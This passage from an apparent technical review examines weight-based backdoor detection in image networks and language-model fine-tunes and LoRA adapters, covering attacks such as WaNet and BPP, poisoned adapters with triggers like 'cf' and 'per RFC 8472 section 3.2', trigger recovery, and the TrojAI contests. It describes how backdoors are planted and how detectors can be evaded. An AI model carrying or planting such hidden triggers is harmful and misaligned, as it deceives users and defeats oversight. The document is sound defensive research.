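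But the test doesn't show how well the detector would work in practice. A grid search can show that good settings exist, but an inspector has to choose n and t before knowing whether the network has a backdoor. The study also reports no results for clean networks, so the false positive rate is unknown. A gap of three standard deviations between the top two classes would be rare if the scores followed a bell curve, but small counts need not follow one. Trying many settings on a clean network would also make a false positive more likely.

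Another possible cause of the mark is how the attackers trained the networks. WaNet and BPP both require control of training, and their networks were less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, clean accuracy was 71.4% for WaNet and 71.9% for BPP, compared with 81.5% to 83.1% for BadNets, Blended, SSBA and TrojanNN. On Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poisoning, it was 62.7% for WaNet, 75.2% for TrojanNN and 76.2% for SSBA.

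The two attacks that the detector finds easily therefore produced networks that differ from the others in their training as well as their triggers. Some of the mark in the weights could come from the unusual training. SSBA also has a faint trigger but only poisons the data, and it is the borderline case, as one would expect if training mattered. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the trigger.

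### Recognising a trigger one token at a time

Karayalçin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the trigger is spread across the tokens. WaNet, SSBA and BPP change the whole image slightly, so the network can detect the change in each token separately. The MLPs use the same weights for every token, so one learned detector can work across the whole image. Attention can then combine these small signals in the summary token early on.

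A static trigger may need a different detector for each position. The Blended attack also covers the whole image, but with a fixed picture of Hello Kitty. One token contains part of an ear and another contains part of a bow, so the network has to learn several features and combine them. On this account, detecting the patches of BadNets and TrojanNN also depends on position.

The evidence for this comes from adding the backdoor direction at one layer at a time. When the researchers added it to all the tokens of clean images, this worked for static triggers from the earliest layers, where the network has not yet moved information about the trigger between tokens, so each part of the pattern is still in its original place. The effects of WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack vary from image to image, and for these attacks a fixed change to all tokens did not reach the normal attack success rate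 in the early layers.

Changing only the summary token generally had no effect in the early layers. The ASR then rose sharply over two or three layers, and this happened earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for static triggers. For SSBA, the rise began at layer 5 or 6 on all three data sets. The researchers also fine-tuned two other designs of vision transformer, DeiT-S and Swin-S, with BadNets and WaNet. WaNet took effect through the summary token from around the middle layers, but BadNets did so only in the last few. (Swin-S has no summary token, so they used the average of all tokens.)

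An early signal in the summary token lets the network push early towards the target class, and the detector measures that push. A patch's signal arrives later, when even a network without a backdoor is assembling evidence for its classes, so large entries in the later output projections would probably be a weak sign of a backdoor. This would explain why the detector misses patches even though removing their direction from the weights disables them.

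The explanation fits Blended better than it fits a small patch. If a patch falls inside a single token, the shared weights could recognise it without knowing its position. Its signal would still come from one token instead of nearly all of them, which might delay it. To distinguish these possibilities, someone would have to vary only the number of tokens a trigger covers.

### What adversarial examples add

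Further evidence comes from adversarial examples, images with tiny changes computed to make a network misclassify them. Karayalçin and colleagues made them from clean images with PGD, a standard method that adjusts the pixels step by step, and limited the change to each pixel to at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They then checked whether the changes activated the same direction as the trigger.

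They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes in activation point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The table gives the average similarity at layer 6 for CIFAR-100 networks with 10% poisoning. "Flipped" means the network now assigns the image to the backdoor's target class.

| Attack | Flipped images, out of 3,200 | Similarity, flipped images | Similarity, all other images |
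|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 128 | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| BPP | 1,327 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| BadNets | 243 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TrojanNN | 22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

In the WaNet and BPP networks, images that ended up in the target class had already moved in the trigger's direction halfway through the network. With BadNets, these images separated clearly from the others only near the end, with similarities to the trigger's direction of 0.29 and −0.02 at layer 11. By then, the similarity may just reflect the network's prediction of the target class.

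The results for SSBA were again inconsistent. On CIFAR-100, only two images flipped, too few to draw a conclusion. On Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poisoning, 2,224 images flipped, and their similarity at layer 6 was 0.81, compared with 0.25 for the other images. With 5% poisoning, only 123 flipped, and their similarity was 0.30. The results for WaNet were also less clear on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. At layer 7, its flipped images had an average similarity of 0.21, but individual images varied widely.

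These results support the idea that WaNet and BPP create a shortcut that starts in the middle of the network and responds to slight changes in the image. They are weaker evidence that faint triggers make backdoors easier to find in the weights. PGD can only make slight changes, so it can imitate a faint warp but not a bright square. The similarity would therefore tend to be higher for faint triggers even if their backdoors were no easier to find.

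### The same pattern in convolutional networks

The transformer explanation can't account for the pruning results on convolutional networks, which have no tokens. In their 2025 study of parameter-space stealth, which included the retest of channel pruning, Xu and Koffas examined 12 attacks and 17 defences. Nine of the defences are designed to remove a backdoor from a trained network, four by pruning neurons and five by fine-tuning.

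They tested whether the backdoors depend on particular neurons (here, channels) by using trigger-activated change (TAC), Zheng and colleagues' measure of how much the trigger alters a channel's output. They deleted the neurons with the highest TAC from networks backdoored with ten of the attacks. For each attack, they found a TAC threshold that lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to a low level and kept clean accuracy high. All ten backdoors therefore depended on neurons that could be removed without much harm to the normal task. A defender without the trigger still has to find those neurons, which was easier for some attacks than for others.

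Of the four pruning defences, only channel pruning works without data. Fine-pruning deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. ANP adds noise to the weights to expose backdoor neurons. RNP makes the network unlearn its normal task and recover it, which reveals neurons that the task doesn't need.

The table gives the average ASR after these and other defences. For GTSRB (traffic signs) and ImageNet200, the average covers channel pruning and two kinds of fine-tuning.

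| Attack | CIFAR-10, four pruning defences | CIFAR-10, five fine-tuning defences | Traffic signs, three defences | ImageNet200, three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 33.9% | 29.8% | 10.1% | 31.0% |
| Blended | 39.7% | 62.0% | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| WaNet | 2.6% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 49.2% |
| Input-aware | 0.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 33.5% |
| BPP | 7.4% | 8.1% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| AdvDoor | 44.6% | 57.4% | 45.6% | 86.7% |
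| Narcissus | 84.5% | 64.2% | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| Adap-Blend | 66.1% | 33.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

On CIFAR-10, the defences on average nearly eliminated WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP, while BadNets and Blended often survived. Results varied widely between methods. ANP reduced all five attacks to below 3%, and only BadNets survived channel pruning.

Xu and Koffas conjecture that attacks with invisible triggers need more influential features inside the network because they change the pixels less. The Lipschitz constant from channel pruning makes this more precise. If B(x) is the image x with the trigger added, and the trigger has to change the network's output by at least M, the network's sensitivity L must satisfy

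L ≥ M / ‖B(x) − x‖

Halving the size of the trigger doubles the minimum sensitivity. If training produces this sensitivity by making a few neurons react much more strongly, a defender should be able to find those neurons more easily.

One of their experiments fits the conjecture. They took the part of their own evasive attack that suppresses suspicious neurons during training and added it to other attacks. BadNets and Blended then resisted ANP much better, but WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP improved only slightly. The researchers suspect that these three can't work without prominent features because their triggers change the image so little.

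### Prominent features, or a quirk of the measurement?

An earlier study by some of the same researchers looked at the features themselves. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, took the 8,192 numbers that a network computes for each image just before its last layer, and trained a mask to divide them into two parts. The training minimised

loss(kept part) − loss(left-out part) + λ · |m|

where m is the mask, |m| is its size and λ sets how strongly to favour a small one. The kept part should lead to the correct class and the left-out part should not. If the left-out part gives a high loss, they take this as a sign of a distinct backdoor feature.

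The left-out loss was 0.26 for BadNets and 0.20 for Blended, compared with 2.34 for WaNet, 2.25 for the input-aware attack and 2.80 for BPP. Xu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor features are much more prominent in the last three.

The size of the masks may explain part of that gap. Measured by the sum of its values, the mask kept about 90% of the features for WaNet and about 96% for the input-aware attack, so the left-out part was nearly empty. With so few features, a network may do little better than guess, and an even guess over ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. The WaNet and input-aware losses are both close to this.

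Xu and colleagues make the same objection about BadNets. Without the penalty on size, the mask kept 98% of the features and the loss on the left-out features rose to 2.17, which they attribute to how few features were left out. Only BPP's loss is clearly above that of a guess. The networks did respond differently to the same procedure, since with the penalty the mask for BadNets kept only about 28% of the features, but the losses alone don't establish that WaNet's backdoor feature is stronger.

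In the same study, the detection results show that a lot can depend on the method. The table gives the number of backdoored networks, out of 20 per attack, that each of three methods detected. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and none of the methods is weight-based. Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that triggers the backdoor. BTI-DBF uses a mask to separate normal features from backdoor features, then searches for a trigger. The last column gives the results for a version of BTI-DBF to which Xu and colleagues added the penalty on mask size.

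| Attack | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| Blended | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| WaNet | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| BPP | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Neural Cleanse found every visible static trigger and no BPP backdoors, while the original BTI-DBF found every BPP backdoor and few of the visible triggers. BTI-DBF found nearly all of the visible triggers once one term was added to its formula, so those triggers had left enough evidence that the original method missed. The same could be true of patches that a weight-based detector misses.

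### Where the pattern breaks

Not all faint triggers are easy to find, and Narcissus is the clearest exception. Its trigger changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 levels, yet its average attack success rate after pruning was 84.5% on CIFAR-10, the highest of the 12 attacks. AdvDoor's trigger is even fainter, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels on CIFAR-10, and the attack survived pruning better than BadNets did.

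Both attacks use computed patterns that already resemble the target class to the network, which may be why the argument about pixel changes fails for them. Adversarial examples exist because ordinary networks are very sensitive to some small changes. A trigger that uses this sensitivity doesn't require training to create more of it. WaNet's warp has no natural connection to the target class, so the network has to learn one.

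Xu and Koffas found that the content of their attack's trigger mattered even when its size stayed the same. They compared three triggers, each limited to 8 levels per pixel, using the same training for each. Random noise had an attack success rate of only 1.3%. A pattern computed separately for each image reached 69.3%, which channel pruning reduced to 46.6%. A single pattern computed for all images reached 98.0%, which fell to 87.9% after pruning.

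Adap-Blend also survived pruning on CIFAR-10, with an average attack success rate of 66.1%. It is a counterexample to the broader claim that stealthy attacks are easy to find in the weights. It was designed for stealth in feature space, and its trigger, a Hello Kitty overlay at 20% opacity, is not especially faint.

The input-aware attack poses the opposite problem for the conjecture. Xu and Koffas count its triggers among the invisible ones, but Wang and colleagues objected to its large pixel changes. If they are right, the attack that pruning removed most completely from CIFAR-10 networks did not have a small trigger.

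The order of the attacks also differs between sets of networks. On ImageNet200, WaNet had a higher average ASR after the defences than BadNets or Blended, and channel pruning alone had no effect on it. On traffic signs, channel pruning reduced BadNets to 0.5% and Blended to 0%, but left WaNet at 18.1% and the input-aware attack at 14.6%. Channel pruning is the only one of the defences that relies on weights alone, and on the traffic-sign networks it removed the backdoors with visible triggers more easily. The ImageNet200 networks also had a different architecture, so the images may not explain the different order there. Of the faint triggers in the table, only BPP's left a backdoor that was easy to remove from every set of networks.

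Removing a backdoor is also only indirect evidence that a detector could find it. Xu and Koffas tried ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, which makes no attempt to locate the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the ASR to 1.0% for WaNet, 2.2% for the input-aware attack and 3.4% for BPP, but left it at 44.0% for BadNets and 99.6% for Blended. The experiments for BAN gave much the same result, except that BadNets stayed even higher, at 87.8%. WaNet, the input-aware attack and BPP may be so fragile that almost any further training erases them, but a fragile backdoor does not necessarily have weights that look unusual.

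The pattern doesn't hold for other weight-based detectors either. The final-layer test of Fields and colleagues found backdoors triggered by solid polygons more reliably than those triggered by filters that alter the whole image. Those filters are visible, so the result isn't evidence about faint triggers. It does show that spreading a trigger over the image can make a backdoor harder to find for a detector that examines a different part of the network.

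None of the three studies tested its explanation with a controlled experiment, which would change only the trigger's strength or its coverage of the image and keep the architecture and training procedure the same. The Blended attack would allow such a test of strength, because its opacity is a single number. The existing comparisons are between whole attacks, and WaNet, BPP and BadNets differ both in what the trigger looks like and in how the attacker trains the network.

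Making a trigger invisible to people does not hide the backdoor in the weights, but the evidence does not show that invisible triggers are easier to find in general. In the vision transformers from BackdoorBench, the WaNet and BPP backdoors left a mark in the early layers that patch backdoors did not. In small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, WaNet and BPP were easier to remove than BadNets. It is still unknown whether their faint triggers caused either result, and Narcissus shows that a faint trigger can also leave a backdoor that is very hard to remove.

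## How well does weight inspection work on language models?

Most people who publish a language model have not trained it from scratch. They have taken a public base model and fine-tuned it, which means continuing its training on a smaller data set for their own task. Fine-tunes are the favourable case for weight inspection, because an inspector can download the same base model and subtract its weights from the suspect's:

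ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

ΔW, the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, contains only what fine-tuning changed. Weights in the same position are also comparable, as they are in fine-tuned image networks.

With a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, the inspector doesn't need to subtract, because LoRA leaves each weight matrix W of the base model unchanged and learns a separate addition to it. The model then uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns and the adapter's rank is 16, then B is 2,048 × 16 and A is 16 × 2,048. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in W.

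People share adapters as separate files, and public hubs host hundreds of thousands of them (Lelle, 2026, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*). Anyone can check that a copy of the base model is genuine by comparing its hash with the published one. If the base model is clean, any backdoor must be in the adapter.

The backdoor is still mixed with what the model learned about its legitimate task, so a detector has to distinguish an adapter that learned both a task and a backdoor from one that learned only a task.

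### Detecting poisoned adapters

A rank-16 adapter adds at most 16 simple components to each matrix. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input, and its singular value σ_j measures its strength. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a backdoor should put much of the adapter's strength into one component, because it is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response.

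Five statistics describe each matrix. The table shows four of them for two invented rank-4 updates, one with singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5 and the other with 9, 3, 3 and 1.

| Statistic | Formula | Even update | Concentrated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ_1 | 5 | 9 |
| Frobenius norm (overall size) | √(Σ σ_j²) | 10 | 10 |
| Concentration | σ_1 / Σ σ_j | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Entropy | −Σ π_j ln π_j, where π_j = σ_j / Σ σ_j | 1.39 | 1.12 |

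The two updates have the same overall size but differ in concentration and entropy. The fifth statistic, kurtosis, measures whether a few entries of the matrix are much larger than the rest.

The researchers computed these statistics for four attention matrices in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter, and trained a logistic regression on them. They built separate detectors for three base models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They calibrated each detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. The triggers were the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the poisoning rates were 1%, 3% and 5%. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

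No single statistic would have achieved this. Averaged over the four matrices, the Frobenius norm had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61. Concentration, entropy and kurtosis had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.98, and each was the best of the five for a different base model.

But the test closely resembled the calibration. The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger and the same poisoning rates, and the clean ones came from data sets already used in calibration. All the adapters changed only layer 21, so the detector didn't have to search for the modified layer. In a comparison of layers, clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to separate in layer 3 or 9. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to establish a very low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters would have about an 8% chance of flagging none out of 50.

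The researchers also checked whether they could identify the attacker's chosen output, the word "HACKED", from an adapter's strongest component. For one matrix in the Llama adapters, they listed the 20 vocabulary items that this component promoted most. At 5% poisoning, the first item related to "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, the list usually contained no related item, so a poisoned adapter can be detectable even when this method doesn't reveal the attacker's output.

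### The fall from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Lelle used adapters that change every layer and detected backdoors perfectly in a small model using a single number. The adapters turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as benign or as "injections", which try to hijack a model with hidden instructions. A backdoored filter labels an injection as benign if it is preceded by the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. One adapter, trained on 546 clean examples and 25 poisoned ones, reached an attack success rate of 100%.

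To score an adapter, Lelle calculates the size of the update to each matrix m, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions:

n_m = ‖B_m A_m‖ / √(d_in · d_out)

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, and d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the matrix. The score is the standard deviation of n_m over all 196 matrices that the adapter changes. It is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. The same score did far worse on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model:

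| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC of this score | Best AUC of any single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.697 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.000 |

At 7 billion parameters, the poisoned adapter had the higher score in only 49 of the 76 possible pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter. The main reason is the random seed, which determines an adapter's starting values and the order of its training examples. All the scores were between 5.73 and 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵) for seed 1 and between 6.23 and 6.42 for seed 42, regardless of how much poison the training data contained. Poisoning raised the average score by about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations in the smaller model.

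Some of the poisoned 7B adapters barely had a backdoor, so a detector could reasonably miss them. Six of the 19 were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, which gave average ASRs of 6% and 26%. But leaving those six out would not make the score reliable. The three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had an average ASR of 96%, and their average score was 6.13, the same as for the clean adapters.

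The perfect result at 1.5 billion parameters also depends on a narrow gap between the clean and poisoned scores. The four clean scores ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the lowest poisoned score was 1.062. That gap is only about a third as wide as the range of the clean scores, so a few more clean adapters might have closed it.

The score may not measure the backdoor. One 1.5B adapter trained on 10 poisoned examples scored 1.113, higher than any adapter trained on 15 or 20, but its attack success rate was only 1.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poison. Each poisoned example repeats a prompt from the clean data with the opposite label. The larger updates could come partly from learning these contradictions, whether or not a working backdoor results.

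AUC did fall for this score, but the study doesn't show that size alone caused the fall. The score was also close to chance on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three models. Four other features separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but this is weak evidence with only three adapters of each kind. A feature that ranked the six adapters at random would separate the two groups perfectly, in either direction, one time in ten, and Lelle's method has 19 features.

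A different detector might also do better at 7 billion parameters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested models only up to 3 billion, but they combined 20 numbers and had far more labelled adapters. Norms were the weakest features in their study but the strongest in Lelle's, where measures of concentration mostly had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. The location of the adapters may explain part of this difference. The adapters in the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues changed only the attention matrices, so the backdoor had to go there. Lelle's adapters could also change the MLP matrices, which grew by 2 to 3% with poisoning, compared with 0.4 to 1.4% for the attention matrices.

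### Reading the trigger from the weights

All these detectors report whether a model has a backdoor but don't identify the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover part of the trigger without using poisoned models for calibration. The method needs the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of it, five to establish what is normal and one as a reference.

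Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito", and the model learns to give the correct one anyway. In the backdoored version, starting the prompt with "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with the user's suggestion even when it's wrong.

If a fine-tune taught a model to watch for "ledger", the matrices that process this word early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it more than other words. The method therefore computes a salience for every token k in the vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one):

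σ_l(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M x_l[k]‖

M runs over the matrices applied directly to the input of one part of layer l, either the attention or the MLP. The vector x_l[k] represents token k when it reaches that layer. ΔW_M is the suspect's matrix minus the same matrix in the reference, which here is a clean fine-tune instead of the base model. The product is the difference between the two matrices' outputs for this token, and the bars denote its length.

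To obtain x_l[k], Khilar runs the base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results. This takes under 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the inspector can reuse the vectors for every suspect without ever running the suspect. A token's original embedding (the list of numbers that represents it at the input) is a simpler substitute, but it becomes less accurate with each layer. In a test on 12 backdoored models, 8 of which had frozen early weights, the top token belonged to the right word in 8 cases with the embeddings and in all 12 with x_l[k].

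Ranking tokens by salience alone works badly. When Khilar computed salience for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to amplify the same directions whatever the task, so tokens along those directions score high every time. Most of the score reflects the base model, even though the method subtracts the shared weights.

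The solution is to compare each token with its own normal score. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and each pair gives one salience for every token. If μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of these ten values, the final score is

z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Token | Salience in suspect | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
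| capital | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| river | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Ranked by salience alone, "capital" comes first. After standardisation, "ledger" stands out because its score is far above normal for that word. Khilar tried both versions of the score on three trigger phrases. The standardised score recovered a trigger token for all three, while the raw score recovered none.

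The method scans the attention and MLP parts of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and keeps each token's highest z. It then discards punctuation and tokens shorter than three letters, and returns the top remaining token. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new trigger phrases, and counted a test as a success if the top token was part of the trigger phrase. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors, meaning those where the attacker did nothing to evade detection. Eight were in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. These 14 models used only six trigger phrases, each with two or three random seeds. The method also succeeded on six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because that model had not learned the task well. An attacker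 who knows the formula can evade detection without weakening the backdoor.

### What the recovered word means

Khilar also trained the models on decoy prefixes, which came with correct answers. The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" included "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", so the word "ledger" was in three of the six prefixes, while "Basalt" was in only one. The high rank of "ledger" could partly be due to how often the model saw it at the start of a prompt.

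A control from the development stage suggests that the backdoor and the repetition both contribute to a trigger word's rank. The test used raw salience, with the base model as the reference, and the trigger "Zenith protocol:". The word "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, 107th in a twin trained to answer honestly, and 18,686th in a generic clean fine-tune. Repetition alone could therefore have moved the word most of the way up the list. In another development test, Khilar used a reference model whose training had included prefixes. The method then found a trigger token for four of six phrases instead of all six, and both misses were words from decoys.

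A high rank shows that fine-tuning treated a word unusually, but not that the scanned weights carry out the backdoor. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 97%. The statistic measures a trace that training leaves alongside the backdoor's mechanism, and this trace can outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, the method still ranked a trigger token first after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor.

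Lelle found a milder version of the same problem. Poisoning increased one type of MLP matrix, the gate projection, more than any other, but the down projection had more effect on the ASR. Lelle tested this by running a poisoned adapter and replacing the outputs of one matrix type with those of a clean adapter, four layers at a time. Replacing the down projection's outputs cut the ASR from 73% to below 30% at 13 of 25 positions, while replacing the gate projection's outputs did so at only 6.

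The recovered word can still help disable the backdoor. On 17 development models, Khilar edited the first six layers so that their input matrices no longer responded to the top token, and the average ASR fell from 100% to 14%. This result differs from that of the reset experiment, possibly because the base model could already recognise the word. Resetting the weights would leave that ability for other layers to use, while the edit removes it from the early layers. Deleting the token from prompts worked just as well. In a comparison on six trigger phrases, it left an average ASR of 5%, compared with 10% for the edit, and didn't reduce clean accuracy.

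These results all come from one synthetic task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples, a much higher share than in the adapter studies. The models were full fine-tunes, not LoRA adapters, and their embeddings were frozen. Freezing the embeddings makes detection harder in one respect, because an unusual change in a word's embedding can reveal that the word is a trigger. The method also discards digits and very short words, so it can't return a trigger made only of them.

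No model in the main test had more than 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar tried the raw salience on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the trigger token ranked between 370th and 666th, but did not run the standardised version on it. The raw salience had also failed on GPT-2-medium, where the standardised version succeeded, so this result is weak evidence of how the full method would do on larger models. The final report of the TrojAI programme, which Khilar quotes, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

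### Triggers made of style or meaning

A method that identifies trigger tokens works only if the trigger has fixed words. An attacker can instead use a property of the whole text, such as its style, so that no single word appears in every triggered input. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these triggers "dynamic" and tests three kinds. In the first, a language model writes a continuation of the original text. In the second, a program rewrites the text in a chosen style, such as poetry. In the third, a program rewrites the text to fit a rare sentence structure, so that "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."

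CLIBE looks for the backdoor by changing the suspect's weights and then running it, so it isn't weight-based detection in the strict sense. To check for a backdoor in a filter for toxic comments, it would start with ordinary texts that the model confidently labels toxic. It adjusts three attention matrices in one layer, within a set limit, until the model labels a small sample of these texts (at most 80) as non-toxic. It then runs the altered model on the remaining toxic texts and computes for each one

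LD = score of the target label − highest score of any other label

A backdoored model already contains a mechanism for producing the target label that ordinary texts don't activate. A small change to the weights can activate it for many texts at once, so their LD values cluster. In a clean model, the change works less consistently on new texts and the values are more scattered. CLIBE measures the scatter as entropy, repeats the test for every pair of labels, and flags the model if the lowest entropy is below 2.0.

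With the change to the weights, CLIBE detected at least 85% of the backdoors for each kind of trigger in news classifiers built from BERT, an older language model. Without the change, it detected at most 7.5%, because the backdoored models treated ordinary texts just as clean models did.

The table gives the share of backdoored models that CLIBE detected. The first two columns average over four data sets, with 40 backdoored models in each. In the last column, the trigger worked only on texts from one class.

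| Trigger | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT, one source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 97% | 98% | 75% |
| Style | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Sentence structure | 88% | 91% | 58% |

CLIBE flagged 0 to 10% of the clean models, depending on the data set. On each data set, PICCOLO, a trigger inversion method that searches for words, found at most 15% of the RoBERTa models with style triggers. Zeng and colleagues also adapted CLIBE to text-generating models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and detected 80 to 100% of the backdoors. Fixed words or phrases triggered those backdoors, which made the output toxic, and the inspector had to know to look for toxicity.

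Zeng and colleagues then scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and flagged three. Two behaved almost normally in tests with all three kinds of trigger. The third, a toxicity filter with over 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with machine-written continuations. The researchers suspect a backdoor, but the test can't rule out that the filter simply handles such texts badly.

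### Do subtler text triggers leave stronger marks?

None of these four studies shows that they do. Zeng and colleagues argue that dynamic triggers involve more abstract features and so require more backdoor neurons than fixed words do, but they did not count the neurons or run the same test on both types of trigger. For fixed words, they combined CLIBE with PICCOLO and changed which weights CLIBE adjusts, so those detection rates are not comparable with the ones in the table.

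The other studies can't settle the question either. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used two triggers, both fixed strings, and detected every backdoor with either one, so there was no difference in detection to measure. Khilar also used only fixed phrases.

The limited evidence weakly suggests the opposite. Sentence structure was generally the hardest of the three dynamic triggers for CLIBE to detect, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to its having fewer explicit linguistic features. Khilar says the salience statistic works least well on triggers made of common words, which are also the ones a reader is least likely to notice.

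The argument that a faint image trigger requires an unusually sensitive network does not apply to text. A comment rewritten as poetry may look natural to a reader, but the rewriting replaces most of the tokens the model receives. A text trigger can therefore be subtle to people but change the model's input substantially, so the network would not need to be unusually sensitive to detect it.

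## What happens when the suspect differs from the models used for calibration?

A weight-based detector needs a reference for what a clean model looks like, usually drawn from a sample of models. The linear classifier learns from labelled clean and backdoored networks, and Khilar's method learns each word's normal score from five clean fine-tunes. Even the final-layer test, which compares rows within a single network, works best with a threshold set using other networks.

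If the suspect model has a different architecture from the calibration models or was trained with different settings, its weights may differ from theirs for reasons unrelated to any backdoor. The detector may then flag a clean model or pass a backdoored one, even when nobody has tried to fool it.

### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI contests, describes how the programme tested detectors on unfamiliar models. The US standards institute NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. In each round they released a labelled training set and kept a test set on their own computers. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software, which NIST ran on the hidden models without internet access, so no team could examine a suspect by hand. Another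 hidden set, the holdout set, showed whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

The labelled sets shrank as the programme went on. The first image round, in June 2020, had 1,000 labelled networks. A question-answering round in 2023 had 120, and two rounds on large language models in 2024 had 12 and 11. The organisers did this partly on purpose, to encourage detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples.

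Even the large sets covered only a tiny part of what a defender might meet. When NIST later studied an image round from 2021, it had about 300 models to analyse, but it calculated that the settings it could control allowed about 900 million different ones.

The organisers usually made the training, test and holdout sets by splitting one collection, so the hidden models resembled the labelled ones. To test detectors on less similar models, they ran the submissions to each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. These submissions included detectors of every kind, not only weight-based ones.

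Most of the detectors did worse on models from outside their own round. The ARM-UCSD team's detectors did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. One of SRI's teams did well in the February 2021 round but not on models from the two earlier rounds. Some of the February 2021 detectors from a Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team did better, working well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones, perhaps because the team had by then seen more types of model.

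The same team's early submissions to the February round show how easily a detector can memorise its sample. Three of them did very well on the labelled networks but poorly on both hidden sets. The next submission did worse on the labelled networks and better on the hidden sets.

### Weight analysis from round to round

Two research institutes, ICSI and SRI, tried weight-based methods on several kinds of model. ICSI trained a standard classifier on statistics for each layer, or each channel within a layer, such as the smallest, largest and average weights, various norms and the singular values. SRI fed histograms of the weights and eigenvalues in each layer to a neural network. It designed this network to ignore the order of the suspect's neurons and layers, partly so that it might work on architectures missing from the training set.

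The table lists the AUCs and each round's average model file size, which is calculated from the total size of each collection.

| Round | Task | Average model file | AUC, ICSI | AUC, SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Several language tasks | 252 MB | Not reported | 0.77 |
| 10 | Object detection | 149 MB | Not reported | 0.88 |
| 11 | Image classification | 145 MB | Not reported | 0.68 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.2 MB | 0.99 | 0.80 |
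| 13 | Object detection | 295 MB | 0.75 | Not reported |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.3 MB | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 15 | Question answering | 572 MB | 0.95 | Not reported |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 69 MB | 0.95 | Not reported |
| 17 | Malware detection | 8 MB | 0.99 | Not reported |
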